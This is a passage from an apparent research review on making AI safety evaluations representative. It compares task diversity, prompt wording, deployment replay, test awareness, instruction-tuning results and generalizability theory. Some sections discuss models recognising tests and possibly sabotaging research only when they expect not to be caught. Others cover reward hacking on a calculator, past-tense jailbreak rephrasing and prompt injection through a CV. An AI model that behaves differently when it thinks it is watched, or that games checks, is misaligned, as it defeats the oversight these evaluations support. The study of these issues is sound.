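A random sample of conversations includes task types, items and wordings together, in about the proportions found in real use. If a tenth of conversations involve help with code, about a tenth of the sample will too, in the users' own words. The forecasts therefore support making a test representative, but they do not show whether the range of tasks or the variety of prompts contributed more to their accuracy. To separate the two, researchers would need to draw smaller samples from the same records, some with many task types and few prompts per type, and others with few task types and many prompts per type.

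The comparison with Challenging Prompts does not separate them either, because those prompts also came from real users. OpenAI chose them because an older model had failed on them, and later training may have fixed those failures without reducing others as much. The failure rate on the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4. In real use, the rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000, so an evaluator who saw only the test results would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

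Even diverse prompts predict behaviour less accurately when they are a poor match for current use. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. These conversations are also varied in task and wording, but they are older. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions from WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing. This makes WildChat useful to outside auditors, who rarely see private records. Auditors also rarely see a model's hidden reasoning. When the graders had no access to it, the average error for dishonesty and similar conduct was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though the difference was not statistically significant.

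Published safety benchmarks look little like ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary where 1 means identical, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 when compared with one another and 0.057 when compared with the user queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the user queries. Kaur concludes that using both does not amount to sampling real use in two different ways.

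The low similarity to user queries is hard to interpret because Kaur gives no figure for how similar user queries are to one another. Two randomly chosen queries, such as one about a recipe and one about a spreadsheet, would probably score low as well. A difference in text also need not produce a difference in behaviour. The WildChat forecasts, for example, remained informative even though the conversations were several years old. Still, the comparison shows that evaluators cannot assume a result on these benchmarks holds for everyday users.

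It also leaves out hostile users, because ordinary queries contain few deliberate attacks. People who build benchmarks of harmful requests are trying to imitate attackers, so AdvBench could be unlike everyday traffic and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging existing benchmarks. A random sample of recruiters' requests to the office agent would similarly give little information about an outsider who plants instructions in an applicant's CV.

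### New uses and rare harms

Past conversations cannot include uses that only became possible later. If a new model can control a user's computer and the old one could not, none of the replayed conversations will include a request to do so. Williams and colleagues found that changes in traffic between successive ChatGPT models had small effects, but those models mostly offered users the same kinds of help. They warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can handle the introduction of major new capabilities.

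A simulation can miss rare harms if it is too small. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The researchers suggest oversampling conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This works only if the evaluator can tell roughly which conversations are risky, and it does not help with failures that depend on a tool or a type of use missing from the old records.

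Simulation can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. The researchers ran an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations only after the model's release, but it would have uncovered calculator hacking beforehand. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which they take as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. This limit assumes that the audit always detects a kind that appears at least ten times in the sample, but calculator hacking is the only kind it is known to have found.

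OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained to work on its own for long periods failed during limited use by staff, in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

Long-running work gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and tests intended for models that work for shorter periods may miss them. Doubling the number of short tasks, or rewording every one, might still not let the model work long enough to fail. Adding long tasks would increase task diversity, but in this case OpenAI learned which ones to add by watching the model at work. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour. Its post is a company's account of its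 own model, and it supports the narrower point that a suite can lack an entire kind of activity without its designers noticing.

### The same prompts in a different product

Even identical prompts can give different results depending on how they are sent to the model. Developers' software usually sends them through an API, a direct connection for programs, whereas most people use a chat website with its own instructions, moderation and search. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared the two routes for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They used 198 questions from the bias benchmark BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. Through each route, they asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 responses in total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

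| Benchmark | API, no search | Chat site, no search | API, search | Chat site, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | 88.5 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 84.4 |

On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the chat site when search was off and lower when it was on. Search lowered the API's score by about eight points and the chat site's by less than two. An evaluator who used the API to estimate the effect of search on the chat site would therefore have greatly overestimated it. Adding questions or rewording them would not have revealed these differences if every test had gone through the API without search.

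Some of the disagreement between the API and the chat site was noise, since responses from the same route also disagreed with each other. On SafetyBench without search, two responses to the same question disagreed in 4.3% of pairs when both came from the API, 8.2% when both came from the chat site, and 10.3% when one came from each. If the route made no difference, all three figures should have been about the same. Across both benchmarks and search settings, responses from different routes consistently disagreed more often than responses from the same route, with odds about 1.5 times as high.

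The two routes differed far more in their sources. When search was on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a typical question appeared in responses from both routes, even though the answers mostly agreed. A safety finding from one route about whether a model relies on trustworthy medical websites, for instance, cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

Encarnación and colleagues studied one model and used questions with fixed answers, so their results do not show how much harmful behaviour would change. In *AgentCIScope*, leak rates differed by 11 points between two harnesses, which suggests that the effect can be at least as large for agents.

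### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%.

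Those evaluations were diverse by most standards. They included tests of scheming, impossible coding problems that invite cheating, software repairs, competition mathematics and questions from OpenAI's private collections. But they all looked like tests. The model's reasoning mentioned obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Adding more evaluations of the same sort would have widened the range of tasks without removing those signs.

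The researchers also checked how often the model's reasoning mentioned, unprompted, that someone might be testing its alignment. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests. Replayed conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of real use, both on this measure and when the model was asked whether a record was a test. This is unsurprising because real users wrote the replayed prompts, but adding more tasks or rewordings to a test cannot provide the same advantage.

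As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the office agent leaks in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in 95% of test runs and 5% of real ones. The evaluator would measure a leak rate of about 1.5%, while the rate in real use would be about 9.6%. Doubling the number of task types or prompts would make the 1.5% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate. The test setting acts like a template shared by every task, so only changing the setting can expose its effect. If the evaluator rebuilt half the tests so realistically that the agent suspected only 5% of them, that half would show a leak rate of about 9.6%, and the difference between the halves would reveal the problem.

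### Suspicious tasks and artificial environments

To make tests less recognisable, evaluators need to know what makes a model suspect it is being tested. The setting might look fake, or the request might be one that nobody would normally make. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research.

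The institute's staff already used Claude Code for their work, so the researchers had records of real sessions. They summarised the tasks in these sessions and reran them in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and the tools. They also ran scenarios there that gave a model a chance to commit sabotage. The researchers could then measure the effect of the environment by comparing the real sessions with their simulated versions, which have the same tasks, and the effect of the task by comparing simulated ordinary tasks with the sabotage scenarios.

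The realistic environment made simulated sessions hard to tell from real ones when the tasks were ordinary, but models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as simulated. When shown one simulated and one real session with ordinary tasks, most of the models tested did worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. For the sabotage scenarios, models often explained that the situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real sessions.

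Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspicious, because the same task in real use would also make it suspicious, and it should behave in much the same way. This holds only if such tasks occur in real use, and the researchers acknowledge that companies probably do not yet deploy models in many of these high-stakes situations. A model might also come to trust a situation it meets every day in deployment, even if it would be suspicious of the same situation in a test.

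The scenarios varied in the aim of the research, the method, whether the model worked alone, and whether it was helping to change itself or another model. Even with this variety, the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. Both mentioned it less often when the research had an ordinary aim, such as improving a model's mathematics, than when it concerned safety.

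The study found no sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged some attempts, but every flagged case the researchers reviewed was a false alarm. This is reassuring evidence that the models don't sabotage research whenever they can, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't do so in deployment. The researchers raise the possibility that a model might sabotage research only when it predicts it won't be caught, in which case it could pass every variation of a scenario it recognises as a test.

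The results on ordinary tasks also come from a narrow sample, since the real sessions were all coding sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at one organisation. Another company's work might be harder to imitate. Still, the study shows that evaluators can improve an environment and measure the gain. In 74% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the institute's sabotage scenarios less test-like than those from the standard version of Petri, the open-source tool the researchers had built on.

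### How evaluators deal with the gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Another study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark scores. Both findings suggest the benchmarks did not include the situations in which the models failed.

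Some gaps, however, come from wording. The same review describes how researchers got past models' safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. An evaluator who added new kinds of harmful request, all in the present tense, would not have found this weakness.

People who build safety benchmarks often do not know whether their tests match real use. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Several did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Those in industry said their companies relied on internal evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on user logs, user feedback and attempts to provoke failures, and they changed constantly as new problems appeared.

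Only one of the five interviewees regularly updated a published benchmark. The others cited the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and the lack of any sign that people used their work. The sample is small and came largely from the researchers' own contacts and social media, so the study cannot show how common this is. But it does describe a practical obstacle to matching tests more closely to deployment, because the people who publish benchmarks rarely see the logs that would show which tasks or wordings to add.

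## Training on more tasks or more prompt templates

Developers face a similar choice between more tasks and more prompts when they train a model. In *instruction tuning*, they further train an existing language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as "Translate this sentence to French". The aim is for it to follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. In 2021 and 2022, several groups varied the number of tasks and the number of prompt templates separately. They measured accuracy on language tests, not safety, and their models were much weaker than current ones.

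### Adding tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters on 62 datasets and called the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation or sentiment analysis. In one experiment, they kept three clusters for testing: commonsense reasoning, answering factual questions from memory, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They trained on one to seven of the other clusters. The average test score rose with each cluster they added except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Each new cluster also added more datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effects of new task types and more data.

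In another experiment, they kept all seven training clusters and used either one or four datasets from each. Using four raised the average score by almost 10%. By the definitions used here, the gain came from more varied material within each task type, not from task diversity. For example, film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp belong to the same cluster because the model does the same thing with both.

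In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared tasks with items more directly. They collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types, each with one written instruction, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on random samples of up to 757 English tasks. Its score on unseen task types rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. Using more than 64 examples per task didn't raise the score further. The examples in a task differed only in their input, so they correspond to items, not wordings.

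More tasks could even make up for a smaller model. A model about a quarter of the size scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, while the larger one scored 48.4 after training on 128. (The score measures how closely a model's answers match reference answers.)

However, many of the 757 tasks were similar. Wang and colleagues kept 12 of the 76 task types for testing, so the training tasks came from at most 64 types, with an average of about 12 tasks per type. Some were steps in building a single dataset, such as paraphrasing a question or rating its quality. A large random sample would therefore mostly add tasks of types that a smaller sample already included.

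### Adding prompts

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset, expecting the variety to keep the model from relying too much on any one phrasing. When they compared one, four and ten templates, the extra templates helped very slightly when training used one dataset per task cluster and not at all when it used four datasets per cluster. They suggest that such a large model may not easily overfit to a single task. Including instructions did help, as their instruction-trained model, FLAN, averaged 55.2 on four kinds of unseen task, compared with 47.0 for a model whose training examples gave only the names of the task and dataset.

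Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that more prompts did help. Their model, T0, was about a twelfth of FLAN's size. They gathered prompts from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to vary their style. They then trained versions of the model with none, one, an average of 5.7 or an average of 8.03 prompts per dataset, all for the same number of steps. They tested each version on 11 datasets from tasks it had not been trained on, using several prompt wordings for each dataset, and recorded the median score and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) across wordings.

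Even one prompt per dataset gave much better results than none. The table shows what happened when they added more.

| Prompts per dataset | Datasets where the median rose | Datasets where the spread fell |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

This evidence is moderate at best. If the extra prompts had no effect and the 11 datasets were independent, the median would still rise on eight or more of them about 11% of the time, and on nine or more about 3% of the time. The datasets also overlap, since three are successive rounds of one test.

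The increase from 5.7 to 8.03 also changes more than the wording. The added prompts reverse or alter the original task, for example by asking the model to write a question that fits a given answer, so they add task types using existing data.

When Sanh and colleagues instead increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, the median rose both times on all five datasets they could still use as unseen tests. The spread fell on only one of the five after the first increase and on two after the second. Training on more datasets therefore improved typical performance but did not reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

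Ye, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Enhancing Zero-Shot Performance of Instruction Following Model*, reported that prompts mattered more than datasets, but they did not retrain the model. Their method, RoSPR, starts from a smaller version of T0 that is already instruction-tuned. They trained a *soft prompt*, a short sequence of numbers placed before the model's input, for each of 230 written prompts. For a new task, RoSPR finds the most similar training examples and uses the corresponding soft prompt.

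Increasing the number of prompts in this library from 60 to 120 to 230, with the number of datasets fixed, kept improving accuracy on four test datasets. Increasing the number of datasets from 8 to 16 to 30, with all their prompts, brought gains that levelled off. Even with the full library, the basic method raised T0's average accuracy over 11 datasets only from 51.2% to 53.2%.

Ye and colleagues attribute the result to answer formats. A soft prompt trained on yes-or-no questions helped on other yes-or-no questions even when the tasks were unrelated. On a natural language inference test, for example, soft prompts from sentiment analysis worked better than those from paraphrase detection, a more closely related task, when both used the yes-or-no format. New prompts often introduced new answer formats, while new datasets within a cluster mostly repeated the old ones. They limit their conclusion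 to cases where the training data already covers enough task clusters.

### Why the results differ

The four groups used "task" and "prompt" for different things, and they measured different outcomes. Tk-Instruct is the model that Wang and colleagues trained.

| Model or method | Added as tasks or datasets | Added as prompts or examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Clusters; separately, datasets within clusters | Short templates | Average score |
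| T0 | Datasets, some from new task types | Longer and more varied templates | Median and spread across wordings |
| RoSPR | Datasets within clusters | Templates, often with new answer formats | Average accuracy |
| Tk-Instruct | Narrow tasks from at most 64 types | Examples with the same instruction | Match with reference answers |

The templates may explain why FLAN and T0 gave different results. According to Wang and colleagues, instructions average 8.2 words in FLAN and 24.8 in the collection behind T0. In one T0 prompt, the user is an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions. Sanh and colleagues suggest that this greater variety is why extra prompts helped T0, but they did not test it. Model size is another possible explanation. If very large models seldom overfit to one phrasing, extra templates should help a smaller model like T0 more. The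 two models differ in both respects, so we can't tell from the published results which matters.

How much extra tasks or templates help also depends on what is already in the training data. Extra templates had a slight effect on FLAN when it trained on one dataset per cluster and no effect when it trained on four. RoSPR's underlying model had already trained on the datasets in the library, so it probably had less to learn from them than a model that hadn't trained on them.

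FLAN and T0 also disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. If extra templates raised scores for bad wordings and lowered them for good ones, the spread could narrow while the average stayed the same. FLAN's finding of no effect on the average is therefore compatible with T0's finding of a narrower spread.

The number of templates is also a poor measure of their variety. T0 scored 32.3 on the tests in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which use long definitions and worked examples, barely above the 30.2 scored by its base model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tests' instructions differed too much in style from T0's training prompts. If so, training on many short prompts did little to prepare T0 for long ones.

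### Variety in safety training

In *safety training*, developers often show a model harmful requests paired with safe replies. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to test separately whether such training works better with more varied vocabulary, more kinds of harm or more attack methods (ways of disguising a request).

For vocabulary and attack methods, they measured the share of harmful prompts whose replies got the highest harm score from a model judge. The table averages their published rates over seven tests. The starting rates differ because the two experiments used different tests.

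| What varied | Before training | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| Attack methods | 37% | 24% with past-tense requests only; 20% with one set of rewriting tricks | 10% |

The researchers reduced vocabulary variety in two ways, and both led to an average of 19%. In one, a model rewrote the requests in simpler words while keeping the harmful aim, which comes close to changing only the wording. The rewrites were also plainer, which could have contributed to the result. In the other, the researchers selected requests that resembled one another, which reduced the variety of items as well as words.

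A model trained on two of 14 categories of harm did somewhat better on those two than a model trained on all 14, but worse on the other 12.

The result for attack methods is harder to interpret because the mixed set favoured strong attacks. Wu and colleagues built this set by disguising each request with one of six methods, chosen at random, and using the disguised version if it got past Llama 3.1 8B. They don't describe any such selection for the two single-method sets.

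This selection also affects how well the prompts work against other models. Against GPT-4o mini, the six methods used separately succeeded between 0% and 13% of the time, with an average of about 7%, while the mixed set succeeded 32% of the time. A random mix of the six should succeed about 7% of the time, so most of the difference probably comes from selecting strong attacks. Selection may also explain part of the benefit in training.

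Every experiment in *TRIDENT* used the same type of task, replying to a harmful request in a chat, so the paper does not compare any of these kinds of variety with task diversity. The results support varying harms, words and attacks within that task type, but they don't show whether a developer should spend the same effort on examples in which an agent handles files or email.

### From training to evaluation

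Unlike training, evaluating a model on varied data doesn't change its behaviour, only what the evaluator knows about it. The office agent from the earlier examples leaks as often after 800 test calls as it did after 400. A kind of variety can therefore help little in training but matter in an evaluation, or the reverse.

Prompt wording affected FLAN's scores more in testing than in training. The number of training templates had little effect on its average score, but its score on some tests depended heavily on the test template. On CB, a natural language inference test with 56 examples, FLAN averaged 64.1% across templates, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points. It scored 83.9% with the template that Wei and colleagues selected for its performance on development data. An evaluator who used only one template because of the training result could have been wrong by about 20 points.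 On a set of easy science questions, the standard deviation across templates was only 0.8 points, so one template would have been enough.

Successful training on many task types can make it less useful to test on many. Suppose a developer trains the office agent on many task types and it becomes equally careful in all of them. The variance between task types, V_type, would then be close to zero, and adding task types would hardly improve the estimate of the leak rate. If the training worked for some task types and failed for others, V_type would be large and the evaluator would need to test many. The evaluator has to test several task types to find out which is the case.

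A safety test can mislead when it covers only what the model was trained on. In the experiment with two harm categories, an evaluator who tested the narrowly trained model only on those two would have thought it safer than it was. The instruction-tuning researchers guarded against this by keeping whole task types out of training and testing on those. Wei and colleagues counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from the same cluster. Safety evaluators could apply the same rule, but they would need to know what the developer's training covered, and outside evaluators often don't.

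### Whether varied training reduces wording effects

T0's results suggest that training on more wordings may make a model respond more consistently, in which case later tests of that model should need fewer wordings. This is an inference, because Sanh and colleagues measured accuracy on language tasks, not how often a model does something harmful. Even for accuracy, the spread across wordings narrowed on only seven or eight of the 11 datasets.

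A model's results can also have a narrow spread because it fails with nearly every wording. The researchers tried GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with ten prompts on one test of natural language inference. It did little better than guessing on nine of them, with a median accuracy of 53% and an interquartile range of only 1.3 points. An office agent that leaks however the user phrases the request would also have a narrow spread.

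The spread in scores across prompt wordings can also widen as a model improves. On one group of test datasets, training T0 on more datasets raised its scores for some wordings, but its scores for others stayed poor.

Developers have probably trained current models on far more varied instructions than T0 received, yet Romanou and colleagues found that typos and odd spacing still change many of these models' answers.

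## Lessons from educational testing and experimental psychology

Decades before anyone tested a language model, educational researchers measured how much a test improved with more tasks, more markers or more sittings. They usually found that adding tasks helped most. Experimental psychologists reached a similar conclusion about the words and pictures they show participants. This evidence comes from people, so its value to a safety evaluator depends on how closely models behave like them.

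### The two steps of generalizability theory

Classical test theory treats a pupil's score as a true score plus a single error term, whatever caused the error. *Generalizability theory* divides the error among its sources, such as the choice of tasks, the choice of raters (who mark the answers) and the day of the test. According to Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in G Theory* (2003), researchers had largely worked out the theory's essentials by 1961, drawing on earlier work by the statistician Ronald Fisher and others. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues gave the classic account in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972).

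The theory's first step is a *generalizability study*, in which researchers give several tasks to a group of pupils, have several raters mark every answer, and estimate a variance component for each source of variation. The second step, a *decision study*, needs no new data. Researchers divide each component by the number of tasks, raters or occasions in a planned test, as in the variance formula for the office agent, to calculate how much error the plan would leave.

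Brennan works through both steps in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (2000), using a science assessment that California ran in 1989–90. Pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations, each with its own task: looking for materials that conduct electricity, classifying leaves, identifying a rock, measuring water and investigating why fish were dying in a lake. Three raters marked every answer from 0 to 4.

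| Source of variation | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Some pupils do better overall | 0.298 |
| Some tasks are harder for everyone | 0.092 |
| Different pupils do well on different tasks | 0.493 |
| Raters, alone or combined with pupils or tasks | 0.005 |
| Everything else, including chance | 0.148 |

For ranking pupils, reliability is the variance between pupils divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance that affects the ranking. It runs from 0 to 1, and test makers often aim for 0.80. With these components, five tasks marked by one rater give a reliability of 0.70. Having three raters mark the same five tasks raises it only to 0.73, and no number of raters could raise it above 0.75. Ten tasks marked by one rater give 0.82 and require ten markings per pupil, compared with 15 for five tasks marked by three raters.

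Making the tasks more alike would also raise reliability. Brennan warns against this, because slight modifications of one task support conclusions about a narrower range of work. A safety evaluator who generates a large suite by rewriting a few prompts faces the same danger, since its results may be consistent only because the prompts are similar.

### Science pupils, riflemen and machinists

The California data come from *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993), which also covers a separate study of 186 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils who did three hands-on tasks. In Paper Towels, they found out which towel absorbs the most water. In Electric Mysteries, they worked out what was inside six sealed boxes by connecting circuits. In Bugs, they tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places, and light or dark ones.

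Shavelson and colleagues compared these results with two studies of military job performance. In one, two examiners watched 150 Marine Corps riflemen do 35 tasks, such as setting up a helicopter landing zone, giving CPR and measuring distances on a map. In the other, two examiners watched 26 Navy machinist's mates do 11 tasks in a ship's engine room, including reading gauges and dealing with casualties. A person's score on a task was the share of its steps they completed correctly.

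The table shows how much of the variation came from different people doing well on different tasks, and how many tasks a test with one rater would need to reach a reliability of about 0.80.

| Test | People | Share of variation | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on science | 50 | 82% | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 49% | 15 |
| California science | 120 | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 60% | 17 |
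| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 35 |

The figure of 23 tasks comes from about 50 of the 186 science pupils. For the California test, eight tasks give a reliability of 0.79, but Brennan requires at least 0.80 and therefore puts the number of tasks needed at nine.

Differences between raters contributed almost nothing in any of the five tests. The results from schools and the armed forces agree, so the large task effect is unlikely to be limited to children or science lessons. But the number of tasks needed varies too much for any one figure to serve as a general rule.

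These studies also do not compare new task types with new items, in the sense used here. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (1998), in *On the Assessment of Science Achievement*, later sorted such tasks by the kind of investigation they require. Paper Towels and Bugs both belong to the type in which pupils compare things while keeping other conditions the same. The 82% in the table comes from these two tasks, so by that classification it is variation between items of one task type. Performance varied a great deal even between the six boxes in Electric Mysteries, though part of that variation was chance. The school results are therefore good evidence for using many different items, but much weaker evidence about whether those items should come from many task types.

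### Task and occasion

A pupil who did badly on Bugs might be weak at that investigation or might have had a bad morning. If pupils attempt each task only once, their scores cannot separate the two explanations, a problem Cronbach and three colleagues raised in 1997. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), by the same team as the 1993 study, reanalysed that study's data and agreed. Some of the variation the team had attributed to tasks came from pupils whose performance on the same task changed from one occasion to another.

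The 1993 report already contained the data needed to see this. Twenty-six pupils did Paper Towels and Bugs in May and again in October. Lasting differences in which task suited which pupil had a variance component of 0.63, while differences specific to a particular pupil, task and occasion had a component of 1.16. With one sitting, the two would have been combined into an apparent task effect of 1.79, only about a third of which was lasting. The exact split is uncertain because the sample was small and pupils could have learned or forgotten something in the five months between sittings.

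The correction undermined one piece of advice from 1993, to sort tasks into similar groups and sample from each, because grouping tasks doesn't reduce the error from a pupil's good and bad days. Adding tasks still helps, because each new task also brings a new attempt. With the components above, two tasks attempted once each leave an error variance of 0.90 from these two sources. Repeating both tasks on a second occasion reduces it to 0.61. Using four different tasks once each takes the same number of attempts and reduces it to 0.45.

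In 1993 the researchers thought that, of their test methods, only direct observation and pupils' notebooks were interchangeable. Their 1999 re-analysis found that computer simulations were just as interchangeable with these two, and that unstable performance limited the agreement between all three. Evaluators who compare two ways of testing a model can likewise mistake unstable responses for a difference between the methods if they run each prompt only once in each. Encarnación and colleagues avoided this when comparing an API with a chat site by also measuring how often responses disagreed within each.

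### Why more participants cannot replace stimuli

Testing more pupils also has limited benefit. Using a sample of eight pupils in each of 15 Californian schools, Shavelson and colleagues calculated how many pupils and tasks would be needed to measure a school's average score, regardless of how other schools did, with a reliability of about 0.80. A school could test 50 pupils on 15 tasks or 100 pupils on 12, so doubling the number of pupils saves only three tasks. The published variance components imply that even with unlimited pupils, a school would need about ten tasks, because a task that is unusually hard, or that suits one school's lessons, shifts that school's average however many pupils attempt it.

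Herbert Clark had made a related criticism of language research in 1973, when he described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Psychologists who compared, for example, people's reactions to nouns and verbs chose a few words of each kind and drew conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. But their statistics treated the chosen words as fixed, so they tested whether the difference would recur with new participants, not whether it would recur with new words.

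As an invented example, suppose reaction times to different words of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, and a researcher uses eight nouns and eight verbs. Even with unlimited participants, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 20 milliseconds, because the 16 words are only a sample. If nouns and verbs really differ by 30 milliseconds, a test that accounts for this sampling would detect the difference only about 30% of the time. With 32 words of each kind, the figure rises to about 85%. If the test instead treats the words as fixed, adding participants makes it almost certain to report a difference even when nouns and verbs in general do not differ, because the averages for the chosen nouns and verbs do.

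Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, extended the argument to planning experiments. They point out that conventional calculations of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, ignore random variation among stimuli. When stimuli are treated as a sample, adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100% if there are few stimuli. Their later review (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes similar problems outside language research. A psychologist who shows people photographs of faces from two ethnic groups usually wants the conclusions to apply to other faces too, and the results of a study of a new therapy should apply to therapists who did not take part.

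Clark's criticism does not apply when the claim covers only the stimuli tested, as when an evaluator rightly treats task types as fixed. Experimenters can also present every word in both conditions, so that a word everyone responds to slowly slows both averages equally. Differences in task difficulty cancel in the same way when two agents attempt the same tasks.

The ceiling that Westfall, Kenny and Judd describe depends on participants sharing the same stimuli. If each participant sees a different set, adding participants also adds stimuli. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* (2018) advises psychologists to add people instead of trials. Additional trials can repeat old stimuli, in which case they correspond to extra runs, and the advice agrees with the finding that repeated runs help less than new items.

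In a safety evaluation, models correspond to participants and prompts to stimuli. If a developer tested twenty models on only five prompts and found that its newer models leak less than its older ones, the result might still be specific to those five prompts. When the claim concerns one model, there is only one participant, so whether the finding generalises depends on the choice of tasks and prompts.

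### Rerunning a model from the same state

Repeated tests are easier to interpret with models than with pupils. A pupil who repeats Bugs in October may remember what happened in May, but an evaluator can restore the office agent, its mailbox and its files to the same starting point and make the same request twenty times. Differences between the results then come from chance in the model's responses, not from the task or anything the agent learned from an earlier attempt.

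Model evaluators can therefore easily avoid the problem that education researchers took until 1999 to correct. Running even part of a suite twice gives an estimate of the variation between runs, which the evaluator can subtract from the apparent variation between items. Evaluators who run everything once, as Romanou and colleagues did for *Brittlebench*, cannot make this correction.

The advantage disappears if the starting state isn't identical. An agent may save notes between sessions, a website it uses may change, or a provider may update the model without notice. Running the same request twenty times in an afternoon also doesn't show how the agent will behave after an update three months later, which is closer to the gap between May and October.

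### Wording and judges

Evaluators can learn little about wording from the school studies. Everyone who attempted a station in the California test presumably read the same instructions, so any effect of the phrasing counted as part of the task's effect. This matters little if pupils are fairly insensitive to phrasing, but models may be more sensitive. Typos and odd spacing lowered every model's score in Romanou and colleagues' tests. Most people would probably have little trouble with them, although the researchers did not test people on the same prompts. Part of an apparent task effect in a model evaluation could therefore come from wording that the evaluator never varied.

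Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls the general difficulty "the problem of one". When a test uses a single essay prompt, we cannot tell from the scores whether a pupil writes well in general or only on that prompt. The California components imply that if two raters marked every pupil's answer to one task, their marks would correlate at about 0.84. A test maker might report that as high reliability, but the reliability of the same scores as a guide to other tasks is only 0.32.

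Averaging the correlations from repeated studies that each use a different single prompt leaves them just as inflated. A small additional study can separate the two effects if the same people respond to at least two prompts. Similarly, a safety evaluator could use one template for most of the suite and run a subset of the tasks in several others. Unlike averaging correlations, averaging harm rates across templates reduces the error from any one template. However, high agreement between judges on a single template is no evidence about the other templates.

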